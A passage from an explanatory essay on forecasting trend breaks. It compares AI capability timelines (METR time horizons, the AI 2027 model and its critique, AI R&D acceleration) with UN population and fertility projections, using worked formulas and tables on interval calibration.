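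The ranking of the groups is weaker evidence than the individual misses. Progress was unusually fast in this period, so the most optimistic groups were bound to look best, and most of the questions depended on the same acceleration. Company leaders have a financial interest in optimism and might do worst in a slowdown. Forecasts over shorter periods were more accurate. In the survey that Epoch AI scored, the median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The largest miss was on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where forecasters expected 62 percent and the best model reached 82 percent.

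### Judgement inside a formula

*AI 2027*, a scenario published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI automating its own development within about two years. One branch of the accompanying statistical model extended METR's 80% time horizon until it reached the level the forecasters had chosen for a "superhuman coder". One forecaster, Eli Lifland, chose a horizon of ten years of work, while a colleague chose one and a half months.

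They also had to decide whether each doubling would be easier or harder than the one before. Let the first doubling take *T*₀ and each later one take a fraction α less time than its predecessor. The time needed for *n* doublings is then

$$t_n = T_0\,\frac{1-(1-\alpha)^n}{\alpha}$$

If α is zero, every doubling takes *T*₀ and growth is exponential. A negative α makes each doubling slower, and a positive one makes growth faster than exponential. The forecasters put about 40% of their probability on an exponential and 40% on a curve with α = 0.1. Their central values were a starting horizon of 15 minutes and a first doubling of 4.5 months. With 167 working hours to a month, the formula gives these waiting times:

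| Change in doubling time at each step | Months to a horizon of 1.5 months | Months to a horizon of 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% longer | 71 | 168 |
| None | 45 | 73 |
| 5% shorter | 36 | 51 |
| 10% shorter | 29 | 37 |
| 15% shorter | 24 | 28 |

These figures exclude a separate part of the model, in which AI speeds up research and brings the dates forward. The choice of α matters more than a disagreement about the required horizon. With α = 0.1, one threshold is 80 times the other, but the dates for reaching them are only eight months apart.

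The blogger titotal, a computational physicist, pointed out why. As *n* grows, the waiting time approaches *T*₀/α, which is 45 months here, so the horizon becomes infinite at that point. The limit doesn't depend on the starting horizon, so a model that began at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes would reach infinity at the same time. The original model also treated the 10 percent figure as exact, though that figure affected the result more than most of the inputs that did have ranges.

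The forecasters argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks requires fewer new skills than going from one-day to two-day tasks. But titotal answered that this might be false for AIs, which have far more examples of short tasks to learn from, and that in any case it didn't justify the specific figure of 10 percent. Two curves could fit METR's past data about equally well even if one predicted an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other predicted a horizon of a few months.

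titotal found another problem by running the model backwards. The formula for AI's help with research made the speed of progress grow exponentially from a present value of about 1.1 times the speed without AI. Extended back to 2022, it implied a speed of about 0.6, as if AI had once made researchers slower. One of the forecasters had separately estimated that AI assistance was adding only 3 to 30 percent to the pace of algorithmic progress. Checking the past in this way requires no new data, and any forecaster can do it before publishing.

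Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, accepted several of these points and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that a widely shared graph did not show a path their model had produced. They still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility and thought no better forecast existed. Lifland conceded that so many adjustable parameters were a reason to distrust the result, but said building the model had changed both their views. Kokotajlo had moved his forecast later largely because of it.

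The results so far are better than the critique might suggest. Lifland and Kokotajlo scored their own scenario in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measured quantities had advanced at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, later revised up to about 75 percent. The 80% time horizon almost exactly matched the model's central path, but advanced at only two-thirds of the pace in the mistaken graph. Revenue was ahead of the scenario, which had the largest AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026. Todd puts Anthropic's actual figure at about $65 billion.

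This success doesn't settle the dispute about α. Going from 15 minutes to 3 hours takes 3.6 doublings. The formula predicts 14 months for this with α = 0.1 and 16 months with an exponential, and the best AIs took about 14 months. But a two-month difference is well within the error of a single METR measurement, and the two curves separate clearly only at much longer horizons.

The group's later AI Futures Model kept the parameter, and different values still lead to very different dates. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call the disagreement about it a huge weakness, along with the uncertainty about which horizon, if any, would mean that AI can replace human programmers. They prefer to measure uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers, and extrapolate the doubling of uplift minus one. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, uplift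 minus one is 0.5, and three doublings raise it to 4, which means engineers work five times as fast as they would without AI. When the trend is extended backwards, uplift approaches one, which avoids the flaw that titotal found in the older formula.

Judgement still has a large effect on the dates. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo shortened the estimated doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months, mainly because of new measurements, and lowered the horizon required for automated coding from three years to one after being impressed by Claude Opus 4.6. At a constant four-month doubling time, the lower horizon alone brings the date forward by about six months.

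By November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all expected AI to surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed progress. They based this on METR's estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, and its guess that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. The new forecast therefore depends heavily on METR's judgement, but AI's acceleration of AI research has begun to appear in measurements. The 2025 model included this effect, which a straight line through past horizons could not.

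### How experts can earn weight

Experts are most useful for judging causes that have not yet affected the data. No past series could show how much automated research would accelerate AI. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much acceleration they would expect if certain hypothetical events occurred. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a larger round of questions about the same mechanism. The tournament results suggest starting from the trend when forecasting next year's value of a well-measured series, and departing from it only for a specific reason.

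Forecasters can set an expert's weight by past performance. If expert *i* starts with weight *w* and gave probability *p* to what happened, the new weight is

$$w_i' = \frac{w_i\,p_i}{\sum_j w_j\,p_j}$$

Suppose the tournament's superforecasters and domain experts start with equal weights. Multiplying the probabilities each group gave to the four AI outcomes favors the domain experts by 65 to 1. But all four outcomes reflect the same surprise about language models. Taking the fourth root counts them as a single question and gives 2.8 to 1, or weights of 74 percent for the domain experts and 26 percent for the superforecasters. This is more cautious and probably closer to what the evidence supports. A trend line with its own interval can be weighted in the same way, so experts have to show that they improve on it.

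Forecasters who earn weight by being accurate on one kind of question may not deserve it on another. In the tournament, short-run accuracy barely correlated with forecasters' views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100, so the scores gave little guidance on whose long-run views to trust. Repeating questions helps over shorter periods. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that its panel answered a question about AI's effect on society in 2025 and again in 2026, and also made near-term forecasts of METR's time horizons. The horizon forecasts can be scored soon enough to affect how much weight the panel gets.

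Conditional forecasts are harder to score, because a forecast of what would happen if investment halved can be checked only if investment does halve. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) reports that specialized AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the abilities still to be tested. These systems are cheap enough to run on hundreds of conditional questions, and some of the conditions will come true, so those forecasts can be scored.

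## Changes of regime

A change of regime is a lasting change in the process that produces a trend, whereas noise only moves a series around its trend. If investment in AI halved and stayed low, for example, the process behind the trends in compute and capability would change. The UN's fertility model includes one change of regime, because demographers had watched it happen in many countries. AI forecasters have seen only a few such changes and still disagree about their causes.

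### The end of a fertility decline

In the UN's model, a country moves from the decline (Phase II) to a partial recovery (Phase III) after two consecutive five-year rises in fertility below 2 children per woman. With the estimates in the 2014 version by Raftery and colleagues, the recovery equation is

$$f_{t+1} = 2.1 + 0.89\,(f_t - 2.1) + e_t$$

where the random error *e* has a standard deviation of 0.10. They estimated the 0.89 from 54 five-year observations in 21 countries: 19 in Europe, plus the United States and Singapore.

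A country with a fertility rate of 1.3 starts 0.8 below the average level of 2.1. After each five-year period, 89 percent of the gap is expected to remain, so after 20 years the expected gap is 0.8 × 0.89⁴ = 0.50 and expected fertility is 1.6, with an 80% interval from 1.38 to 1.82. The UN's older method added 0.05 every five years until fertility reached 1.85, which would have given 1.5. If the gap closes at the same rate but the average level is 1.85, as in the revised model, expected fertility after 20 years is about 1.5. If the level is 1.5, the revised model's estimate for Singapore, it is 1.4.

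Requiring two rises prevents a single rise from being counted as a recovery, but it takes ten years to confirm that a country has changed phase. The rule also selects countries by their outcome, because a country whose fertility stays low without rising twice never enters the sample from which demographers estimate the recovery. The 54 observations average fewer than three per country, or about 13 years, whereas the equation takes 30 years to close half of any gap. No country had been in Phase III long enough to show where its recovery would end.

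Singapore met the rule by 2010, but its fertility fell from 1.24 in 2015 to 0.87 in 2025, according to *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time* (Aris, 2026). Starting from 1.24, the 2014 equation gives an expected rate of 1.42 for 2025, with an 80% interval of 1.25 to 1.59. Lowering the long-run level to 1.5 moves the interval to 1.12 to 1.47, which is still above the observed rate. The equation describes five-year averages, and single years vary more, but that can hardly explain a miss this large. In the model, a country's fertility cannot leave Phase III and start declining again.

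There is still good reason to expect some recovery in fertility. Raftery and colleagues call it a well-documented trend, citing 2009 work by the demographers Mikko Myrskylä, Hans-Peter Kohler and Francesco Billari. In addition, while women are postponing births, fewer births occur each year, so the total fertility rate drops below the number of children women eventually have. It rises again when the postponement stops. This is a reason to expect a partial recovery in countries where women have been postponing births, but not to expect any particular long-run level.

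### When world population will peak

More than half of all countries now have fertility below 2.1 children per woman, so the path fertility takes after it declines has a large effect on world population. Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) describes how the UN's medium projection has changed. The 2019 edition projected 10.9 billion people in 2100, with the population still growing. The 2022 edition projected a peak of 10.4 billion in 2086, and the 2024 edition projected a peak of just under 10.3 billion in 2084.

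The projected world population for 2100 is now 10.2 billion, only 6 percent below the 2019 projection. Yet the UN Population Division reports that the probability of a peak this century rose from about 30 to 80 percent in a decade. This probability can change sharply even when the projected total changes little, because a peak depends on whether growth is above or below zero. In the latest projection, population shrinks by only about 0.06 percent a year between the peak and 2100, so a small revision to fertility can move many simulated futures between growth and decline.

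A change from 30% to 80% doesn't prove that the earlier probability was badly calibrated. Let *q* be the chance that a well-calibrated forecaster's probability will rise from 30% to 80% at some point. The event happens in at least 80% of those cases, so

$$0.8\,q \le 0.3$$

and *q* is at most 37.5%. Such a revision should be fairly uncommon, but it isn't extraordinary. What would be worrying is a series of revisions in the same direction, because a forecaster could have predicted the later ones from the earlier ones.

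The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick think the UN should lower its population projections much further. In *Terra Incognita* (August 2026), they argue that humanity is probably already below replacement fertility, whereas in the UN's central projection fertility doesn't fall below replacement for another two decades. Aris reports that they put the population peak at about 9 billion around 2056, some three decades before the UN's. They also put the world's replacement level near 2.20 instead of 2.1, because more children die young in poor countries.

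Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick fitted a single-factor model to fertility in 236 countries. The model separates a component common to all countries from each country's own trend. The common component peaked in 1978. The country trend is negative in 219 countries and has levelled off in none. They find the steepest falls in low- and middle-income countries, and among poorer and less educated women, whose fertility had helped to keep the world average up. They think that income, housing costs, childcare, education and urbanisation don't explain the pattern.

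Their most direct evidence against the UN's projections is that 37 countries recorded about 1.65 million fewer births than projected, a shortfall of 9.3 percent. Those figures imply about 18 million projected births. If they cover one year, that is around 13 percent of the world's births, so they don't show how large the error is elsewhere.

A peak of 9 billion would also require fertility to fall very fast and stay well below replacement for much of the period to 2054. The UN Population Division estimates that today's young age structure alone will add about 1.4 billion people by then, which would take the population from 8.2 to 9.6 billion. Fertility could fall that fast, but assuming that declines will continue because none has yet levelled off repeats the reasoning of the American demographers who failed to predict the baby boom. The recent shortfall in births is a good reason to lower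 the UN's near-term projection, but it is weaker evidence about fertility in the 2050s, when many mothers will be women who haven't yet been born.

### Epidemics and wars

Large shocks don't always last. Deaths in 2020 were about 5 million higher than in 2019, and they rose further in 2021. Our World in Data reports that life expectancy fell sharply around the world but had returned to roughly its 2019 level by 2022. Russia recovered much more slowly from the Soviet collapse. According to Aris, male life expectancy there fell from 64.2 years in 1989 to 57.6 in 1994 and took most of two decades to recover.

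The UN's basic life-expectancy equation doesn't distinguish temporary changes from lasting ones, because it starts each period from the previous period's level. If a pandemic temporarily lowers life expectancy by two years and a forecaster starts from that low point, the projection stays close to two years too low for decades. The forecaster has to model the drop as temporary or start from the pre-pandemic level.

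HIV/AIDS needed different treatment because it changed mortality for much longer. Raftery and colleagues left 38 countries with generalized epidemics out of their 2014 projections, citing their very different mortality patterns. This kept the epidemic from distorting the estimates for other countries, but it also left some of the places with the most uncertain futures without a probabilistic forecast.

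Raftery and colleagues accounted for wars in one part of their model, the gap between male and female life expectancy. Conflicts often kill many more men than women, so they occasionally make this gap extreme. The model therefore gives errors in the gap a *t* distribution with two degrees of freedom, which has much heavier tails than a normal distribution. An error of more than five times the distribution's scale has a probability of about 3.8 percent, compared with less than one in a million under a normal distribution with the same scale. An AI forecaster could use heavy-tailed errors for an unusually good or bad benchmark result. Heavy tails make the fitted trend less sensitive to a single extreme value, but they also delay the detection of a new regime if that value is its first sign.

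### The arrival of reasoning models

The best-documented break in AI progress came in 2024, around the release of the first reasoning models. Epoch AI tested for it in April 2026 with four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index built from several mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a machine-learning test.

Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each measure. One was a straight line, another used separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and a third was a line that could bend once, at a date chosen from the data. The other five curved upwards at different rates. The fastest was a hyperbola, which becomes infinite at a finite date.

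To compare the curves, Epoch AI fitted each one to the data up to an early cutoff, used it to predict later results, then added one more observation and repeated the process. For the ECI, the first cutoff was June 2024. Epoch AI decided in advance to judge the curves mainly on their errors over the following six months. A curve that fits the past closely but predicts badly scores poorly on this expanding-window test. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for instance by using only record-setting models or by including all the main numbered releases, and checked whether dropping a few observations changed which curve did best.

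The pair of lines did best across the first three measures, and the fourth, WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Several upward curves also did well on individual measures, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools, and recent training may not have targeted those conditions. But Epoch AI also had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed an acceleration. The measures that did accelerate cover mostly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers automatically. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have accelerated as much.

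The test is close to a real forecast except in its choice of curves. In January 2024, the first cutoff for the time horizon, nobody outside the companies could have proposed separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, because no reasoning models had appeared. The results show that the distinction describes the break well and would have helped a forecaster once reasoning models existed, but they don't show that anyone could have predicted the break.

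Even the date of the change depends on the measure. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best ECI score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024, while growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024. If reasoning caused both breaks, the fitted ECI date is about five months too early. Other changes in the same months, such as heavier use of reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts), may also have contributed.

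### A break in pretraining loss

Another break has appeared in a measure that barely registered the first. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word. Its loss, or log-perplexity, on text it has not seen is

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_i$$

where *pᵢ* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this measure doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

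In November 2026, OpenAI published the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample from its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line with one bend:

$$L = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\,t-\tau)$$

Here τ is the date of the bend, *b* is the slope before it and *b* + *c* is the slope after it. They put the bend in February 2026. Loss fell by 0.022 a year before the bend and by 0.156 a year after it, which is 7.1 times as fast. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity (e to the power *L*) fell by about 2 percent a year before the bend and by 14 percent a year after it. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR now gives a range of roughly four to ten for this ratio of slopes, depending on how it fits the trend.

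The slow pace before the break accounts for much of the ratio. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied the accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly, and Techkoll reports that METR attributes part of the difference to OpenAI's flat earlier record.

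If gw is right, the fall should slow once OpenAI has used up its backlog. The two fitted slopes average out to a decline of about 0.05 a year over the four years from late 2022 to late 2026. A return to roughly that pace in 2027 would support the backlog explanation, while another year at 0.156 would point to a lasting change. The break could also be a measurement artefact, because the sample of text is small and OpenAI changed how its models divide text into tokens during the period. Mowshowitz thinks this is possible but unlikely.

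The ECI and METR's own capability index show no break at that time. METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, such as long chains of reasoning, and that this can raise benchmark scores even when loss barely changes. This hypothesis fits the earlier break. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. At 14 points a year, that difference equals about 19 months of progress. Forecasters would have missed most of the gains from reasoning if they had tracked only loss, and the change in pretraining if they had tracked only the ECI.

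### Whether AI is speeding up its own research

The cause of a break affects the forecast. A new training method that every company eventually adopts could raise the slope once and leave it there. If better AI makes AI research faster, the slope could keep rising.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the source of the earlier estimates that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed and that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. METR's staff spent over eleven weeks at the company, interviewing employees and studying internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave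 estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason for the acceleration.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check how it reached the 80 percent. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* publicly reports an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

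The main rival explanation is that Anthropic caught up with a change OpenAI had already made. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a pseudonymous blogger's running thread, set this out in November 2026. OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Each company's progress was roughly linear before and after its break, and the frontier did not become four times as fast. Nobody had attributed OpenAI's break to AI doing research, because the agents of 2024 were too weak. Anthropic's similar break may therefore also have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which it adopted a year after OpenAI.

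METR's own results give this some support. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4 times instead of 1.9. METR also thinks that factors other than AI probably influenced the start of the acceleration in late 2025. But similar changes in slope can have different causes, and METR saw internal data that nostalgebraist did not. AI assistance has very likely contributed, though the public evidence doesn't establish that it contributed 80 percent.

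A steeper slope is also hard to tell from a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a jump at Claude Mythos with no change in pace could fit Anthropic's public models, but not the internal models METR added. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep also fits quite well. METR's faster trend is about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before the break, so dprkay's new slope would be about 25. After another year, that fit would differ from METR's by only 4 points, while a jump with no change in slope would fall 14 points behind METR's trend. If METR is right, more data should soon rule out a pure jump, but the other two fits will take longer to separate.

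OpenAI is a better test of the cause because it has used large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning since 2024. A second lasting acceleration in its capability scores would be hard to attribute to late adoption of that method. Another new method could still be the cause, but several such accelerations at different companies would strengthen the case that AI is driving them.

### Finding a break and allowing for the next one

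Forecasters can date a break fairly accurately once they have enough data on both sides of it. The estimated date is where the lines fitted before and after the break cross. Suppose time horizons double every seven months before the break and every 3.6 months after it, the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported in November 2026. The trends then separate by 1.62 doublings a year. If each fitted line has a standard error of 0.2 doublings near the crossing, the estimated date has a standard error of about two months.

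Detecting the break as it happens takes longer. Assume that METR measures a new record model every two months and that a forecaster knows the old trend exactly. The table shows how strong the evidence for the faster trend is on average, in standard errors, for measurement errors of 0.5 doublings and of 0.93 doublings, the error estimated earlier for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Months since the break | Gap between trends (doublings) | Evidence with error of 0.5 | Evidence with error of 0.93 |
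|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.27 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.81 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| 8 | 1.08 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 1.35 | 4.0 | 2.2 |

With the noisier measurements, the evidence takes about ten months to exceed two standard errors. By then, the horizon is 2.5 times what the old trend predicts. A real forecaster also has to estimate the old trend and search for the date of the break, and a search over many dates will often find an apparent break in pure noise. Epoch AI therefore penalized extra parameters when it decided whether to fit a trend line with a bend.

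Before a trend breaks, the data are consistent with both a break and a continuation. Knowing the causes can help, but even well-informed people often underestimate their effect. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

A line with a dated break summarizes the past well, but used alone as a forecast it assumes there won't be another break. A forecaster can instead assign a yearly chance of a new one. If breaks occur at random at a constant average rate, and past data contain *k* of them in *T* years, a standard weak prior for the rate gives the chance of at least one in the next *s* years as

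$$1-\left(\frac{T}{T+s}\right)^{k+1/2}$$

One break in four years implies a 28 percent chance of another within a year. This is itself an average over great uncertainty, because an 80% interval for the underlying yearly chance runs from 7 to 54 percent. Counting two breaks raises the average to 43 percent, and counting none lowers it to 11 percent, so the dispute over whether Anthropic's acceleration was a separate event matters here. (Lindy's law is the same formula with an exponent of one.)

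The forecaster must also decide how steep the trend could be after a break. All the recent breaks discussed here were accelerations, so a simulation that drew new slopes only from them would never produce a slowdown. Demographers had a better basis for Phase III, with data from 21 countries, but even that sample misled them about Singapore.

A forecaster who is unsure what comes next can use a mixture of several models, giving each a weight and simulating that share of futures from it. For the country with fertility of 1.3, one model has fertility recovering towards 2.1 according to the 2014 equation. In the other, fertility has no tendency to recover and changes only by random errors of the same size.

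| Model | Expected fertility after 20 years | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery | 1.60 | 1.38 to 1.82 |
| No recovery | 1.30 | 1.04 to 1.56 |
| Equal mixture of both | 1.45 | 1.13 to 1.75 |

If fertility does not recover, the recovery model's "80%" interval contains the outcome only 34 percent of the time. The mixture's interval contains it about 80 percent of the time under either model, but is 40 percent wider. A mixture usually does better than averaging the models' parameters, because averaging recovery with no recovery gives a slow recovery that neither model predicts.

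Mixtures suit AI because, as Epoch AI found, several curves often predict recent data about equally well. New results can shift the weights between them. But a mixture covers only the regimes its maker includes, so it works best when the forecast also includes a chance each year of some other break, followed by any of a wide range of slopes, including slower ones.

### Breaks that would slow compute

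Growth in compute depends on money, land, electricity and permission, and a change in any of these could slow it down. A change in financing would mainly affect the growth rate. Suppose training compute grows fivefold a year and a loss of investor confidence halves its growth rate on a log scale, to 2.2-fold a year. After three years, compute would be 11 times lower than on the old trend. A one-year freeze on expansion followed by growth at the old rate would leave it only five times lower, because compute would stay one year behind the old trend.

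If local opposition blocks a data centre in one town, the company may lose months finding another site, but if many places refuse at once, suitable sites become scarce and growth slows everywhere. Forecasters should have some warning, since the largest data centres take up to two years to build and chip factories take longer. Refused permits, cancelled orders and rising borrowing costs would usually appear in the data before growth in training compute slowed, but they would be less useful for predicting how long the slowdown might last.

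Laws and agreements between companies could cause a more abrupt break, but their effect would depend on what they limit. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based on pretraining loss and other measures. Each company would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a certain milestone. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to Lorica, Anthropic pointed out that companies would have an incentive to get more from reinforcement learning instead, and could use the wait to find better ways to train. Loss would then stop falling while capability scores kept rising. When the limit was lifted, loss might drop quickly, as it did at OpenAI in 2026 if gw's explanation is correct.

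A constant yearly chance of a break also ignores that faster progress makes a deliberate slowdown more likely, because it gives governments and companies more reason to act. METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed came out amid calls for a slowdown (AP 2026). A forecaster could let the chance of new restrictions rise with the pace of progress in each simulated future. The fastest futures would then often include a slowdown, which would lower the top of the interval for compute more than its middle. Past data are little help in estimating how strong this effect is. Governments may also fail to change a trend they want to change. Singapore has committed nearly S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives for the 2026 financial year, after a decade in which its fertility kept falling.

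## How errors grow with time, and how intervals are tested

A possible break, correlated drivers and errors in past data are reasons to widen an interval, but they don't show whether its width is right. The best check is to compare old forecasts with what happened. Demographers can do this with projections going back to the 1950s, and researchers who study technology have done it for the costs of products from transistors to milk.

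### Forty years of population forecasts

The National Research Council's *Beyond Six Billion* (2000) compared past UN and World Bank projections with later estimates. The projected world totals were fairly accurate. In 1958 the UN projected 6.28 billion people for 2000, which was 3.6 percent above its 1998 estimate of 6.06 billion. The worst projection, from 1968, was 7 percent too high. These errors look small partly because the world already had about 2.9 billion people in 1958. The error in the 1958 projection was about 7 percent of the population growth from 1958 to 2000.

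Percentage errors for single countries were about eight times as large as those for the world total, where many of the countries' errors cancel out. The table shows the average size of countries' errors, regardless of whether they were too high or too low.

| Years ahead | Population | Total fertility rate | Life expectancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 3% | 0.34 children | 1.8 years |
| 10 | about 7% | 0.57 children | 3.0 years |
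| 25 | about 14% | 0.80 children | 4.3 years |

The average population error was 4.8 percent after five years and 17 percent after thirty. If errors in the growth rate had been independent from year to year, the population error would have grown with the square root of time, or 2.4-fold between year five and year thirty. It grew 3.5-fold, which suggests that errors in the growth rate tended to persist.

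The errors in the first row existed before the forecast began, because demographers started from figures that later censuses corrected. The UN changed its estimate of the world's 1950 population 17 times by 1996, and Nigeria's 1991 census lowered estimates of its population by almost 30 percent. Wrong starting figures explained at least 60 percent of the bias in five-year projections but only about 10 percent in 30-year ones.

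Small countries were the hardest to project. Over 20 years, the average error was 19 percent for countries with under a million people and 4 percent for those with at least 100 million. Forecasters take more care over large countries, and a sudden movement of workers or refugees can change a small country's population by more than 5 percent in a year. Projections for the Middle East and North Africa were off by almost 25 percent on average after 25 years, partly because of migration.

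UN forecasts of population growth at first improved with experience, and those from the late 1960s had about two-thirds the error of those from the late 1950s. But when the National Research Council compared projections of the same length, it found only weak evidence of improvement after 1970. It also tested a naive rule that kept population growth rates constant, which would have had about a third more error than the official projections for countries but nine times more for the world, probably because the rule's errors for countries mostly went in the same direction and so didn't cancel out.

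### Setting the width from past errors

The simplest way to use such a record is to base the width of the next interval on the size of past errors. The National Research Council did this for the UN's 1998 projection, using errors in countries' growth rates from four UN projections published between 1973 and 1994. It based 85 percent of each country's error variance on the country's own record and 15 percent on its region's, a simple form of shrinkage. It assumed a correlation of 0.375 between the errors of countries in the same region and simulated 10,000 futures.

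For 13 large countries, the median width of the 95% interval after 50 years was 73 percent of the projected population, while the gap between the UN's high and low variants was 31 percent. For the world, the interval was narrower than the gap between the variants, at 22 percent compared with 32 percent. In past projections, the range between the variants contained the actual world population in 70 percent of cases, but a region's population less than 20 percent of the time five years ahead and about 40 percent of the time after 20 years or more.

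This method assumes that today's forecasters make errors as large as their predecessors' errors. The panel also had at most four errors per country at each horizon. To get more, a forecaster can apply a simple rule, such as constant fertility, from every past year and measure the errors. Those errors are usually larger than a real forecaster's, so the resulting intervals tend to be too wide. AI forecasters have few old forecasts to learn from, but they could extrapolate a straight line from each past year and measure its errors in the same way.

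Prediction intervals can be far too narrow if nobody has checked them against past errors. *Empirical evaluation of prediction intervals for cancer incidence* examines 200 predictions of cancer cases in the five Nordic countries, made from data up to 1987. The 95% intervals contained only 52 percent of the outcomes ten years later. The figure was 88 percent in Iceland, the smallest country, and 25 percent in Sweden, the largest. We would expect this pattern if the intervals allowed for chance variation in the number of cases, which is relatively small when there are many cases, but not for a wrong trend. Similarly, an AI benchmark with thousands of questions may give very precise scores without making next year's score easy to predict.

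A forecaster can also correct the width of the intervals directly. *Constructing prediction intervals for the age distribution of deaths* (2025) divides Japanese data into three sets: one for fitting a model, one for adjusting its intervals until they contain the stated share of outcomes, and one for testing the result. If a model's 80% intervals contain only 65% of the outcomes in the second set, and the errors follow a normal distribution, the forecaster has to widen the intervals by 37%. The third set is necessary because the intervals have already been adjusted to match the second.

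### Testing the UN's model on 1990 to 2010

Raftery and colleagues tested their population model by fitting it to data from 1950 to 1990 and making projections for 159 countries over the next 20 years. They then compared its intervals with the actual populations, fertility rates and life expectancies. A hold-out test like this measures a model's accuracy only on data it was not fitted to. In *Bayesian Probabilistic Projections of Life Expectancy for All Countries*, Raftery, Chunn and colleagues (2013) tested the life-expectancy model separately, fitting it to data from 1950 to 1995.

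Raftery and colleagues describe the population model's intervals as "reasonably well calibrated", though in Liu and Raftery's later test, the fertility model's 80% intervals contained only 74% of the outcomes.

The 159 countries had almost 90 percent of the world's population but did not include many of the hardest cases. Raftery and colleagues excluded 30 countries and areas with fewer than 100,000 people, as well as the countries with generalized HIV epidemics. A forecaster in 1990 could not have known exactly which countries the epidemic would affect so badly. The National Research Council found that 20-year projections of life expectancy in sub-Saharan Africa had been almost five years too high, so including these countries would probably have made the intervals look worse.

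Even a perfect result in a 20-year test would be weak evidence about an 80-year forecast. Errors in fertility have barely begun to compound by then, and some of the most important changes happen later. In *The United Nations Probabilistic Population Projections*, Alkema, Gerland and colleagues give an 80% interval of 41 to 126 million people for Burkina Faso in 2100, compared with 15 million in 2010. Fertility there was 6.1 children per woman, and they expected it to fall by about 0.4 every five years. It would still be about 4.5 after 20 years, so a 20-year test couldn't show how the decline ends.

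A 20-year test also can't easily distinguish models that diverge later. Suppose a country's fertility is already at the long-run level in the UN's 2014 recovery equation, but in reality nothing pulls it back there after a random error, so the errors accumulate.

| Years ahead | 80% interval from the recovery equation | 80% interval if errors accumulate | Outcomes inside the recovery equation's interval |
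|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | ±0.22 children | ±0.26 children | 73% |
| 80 | ±0.28 children | ±0.51 children | 51% |

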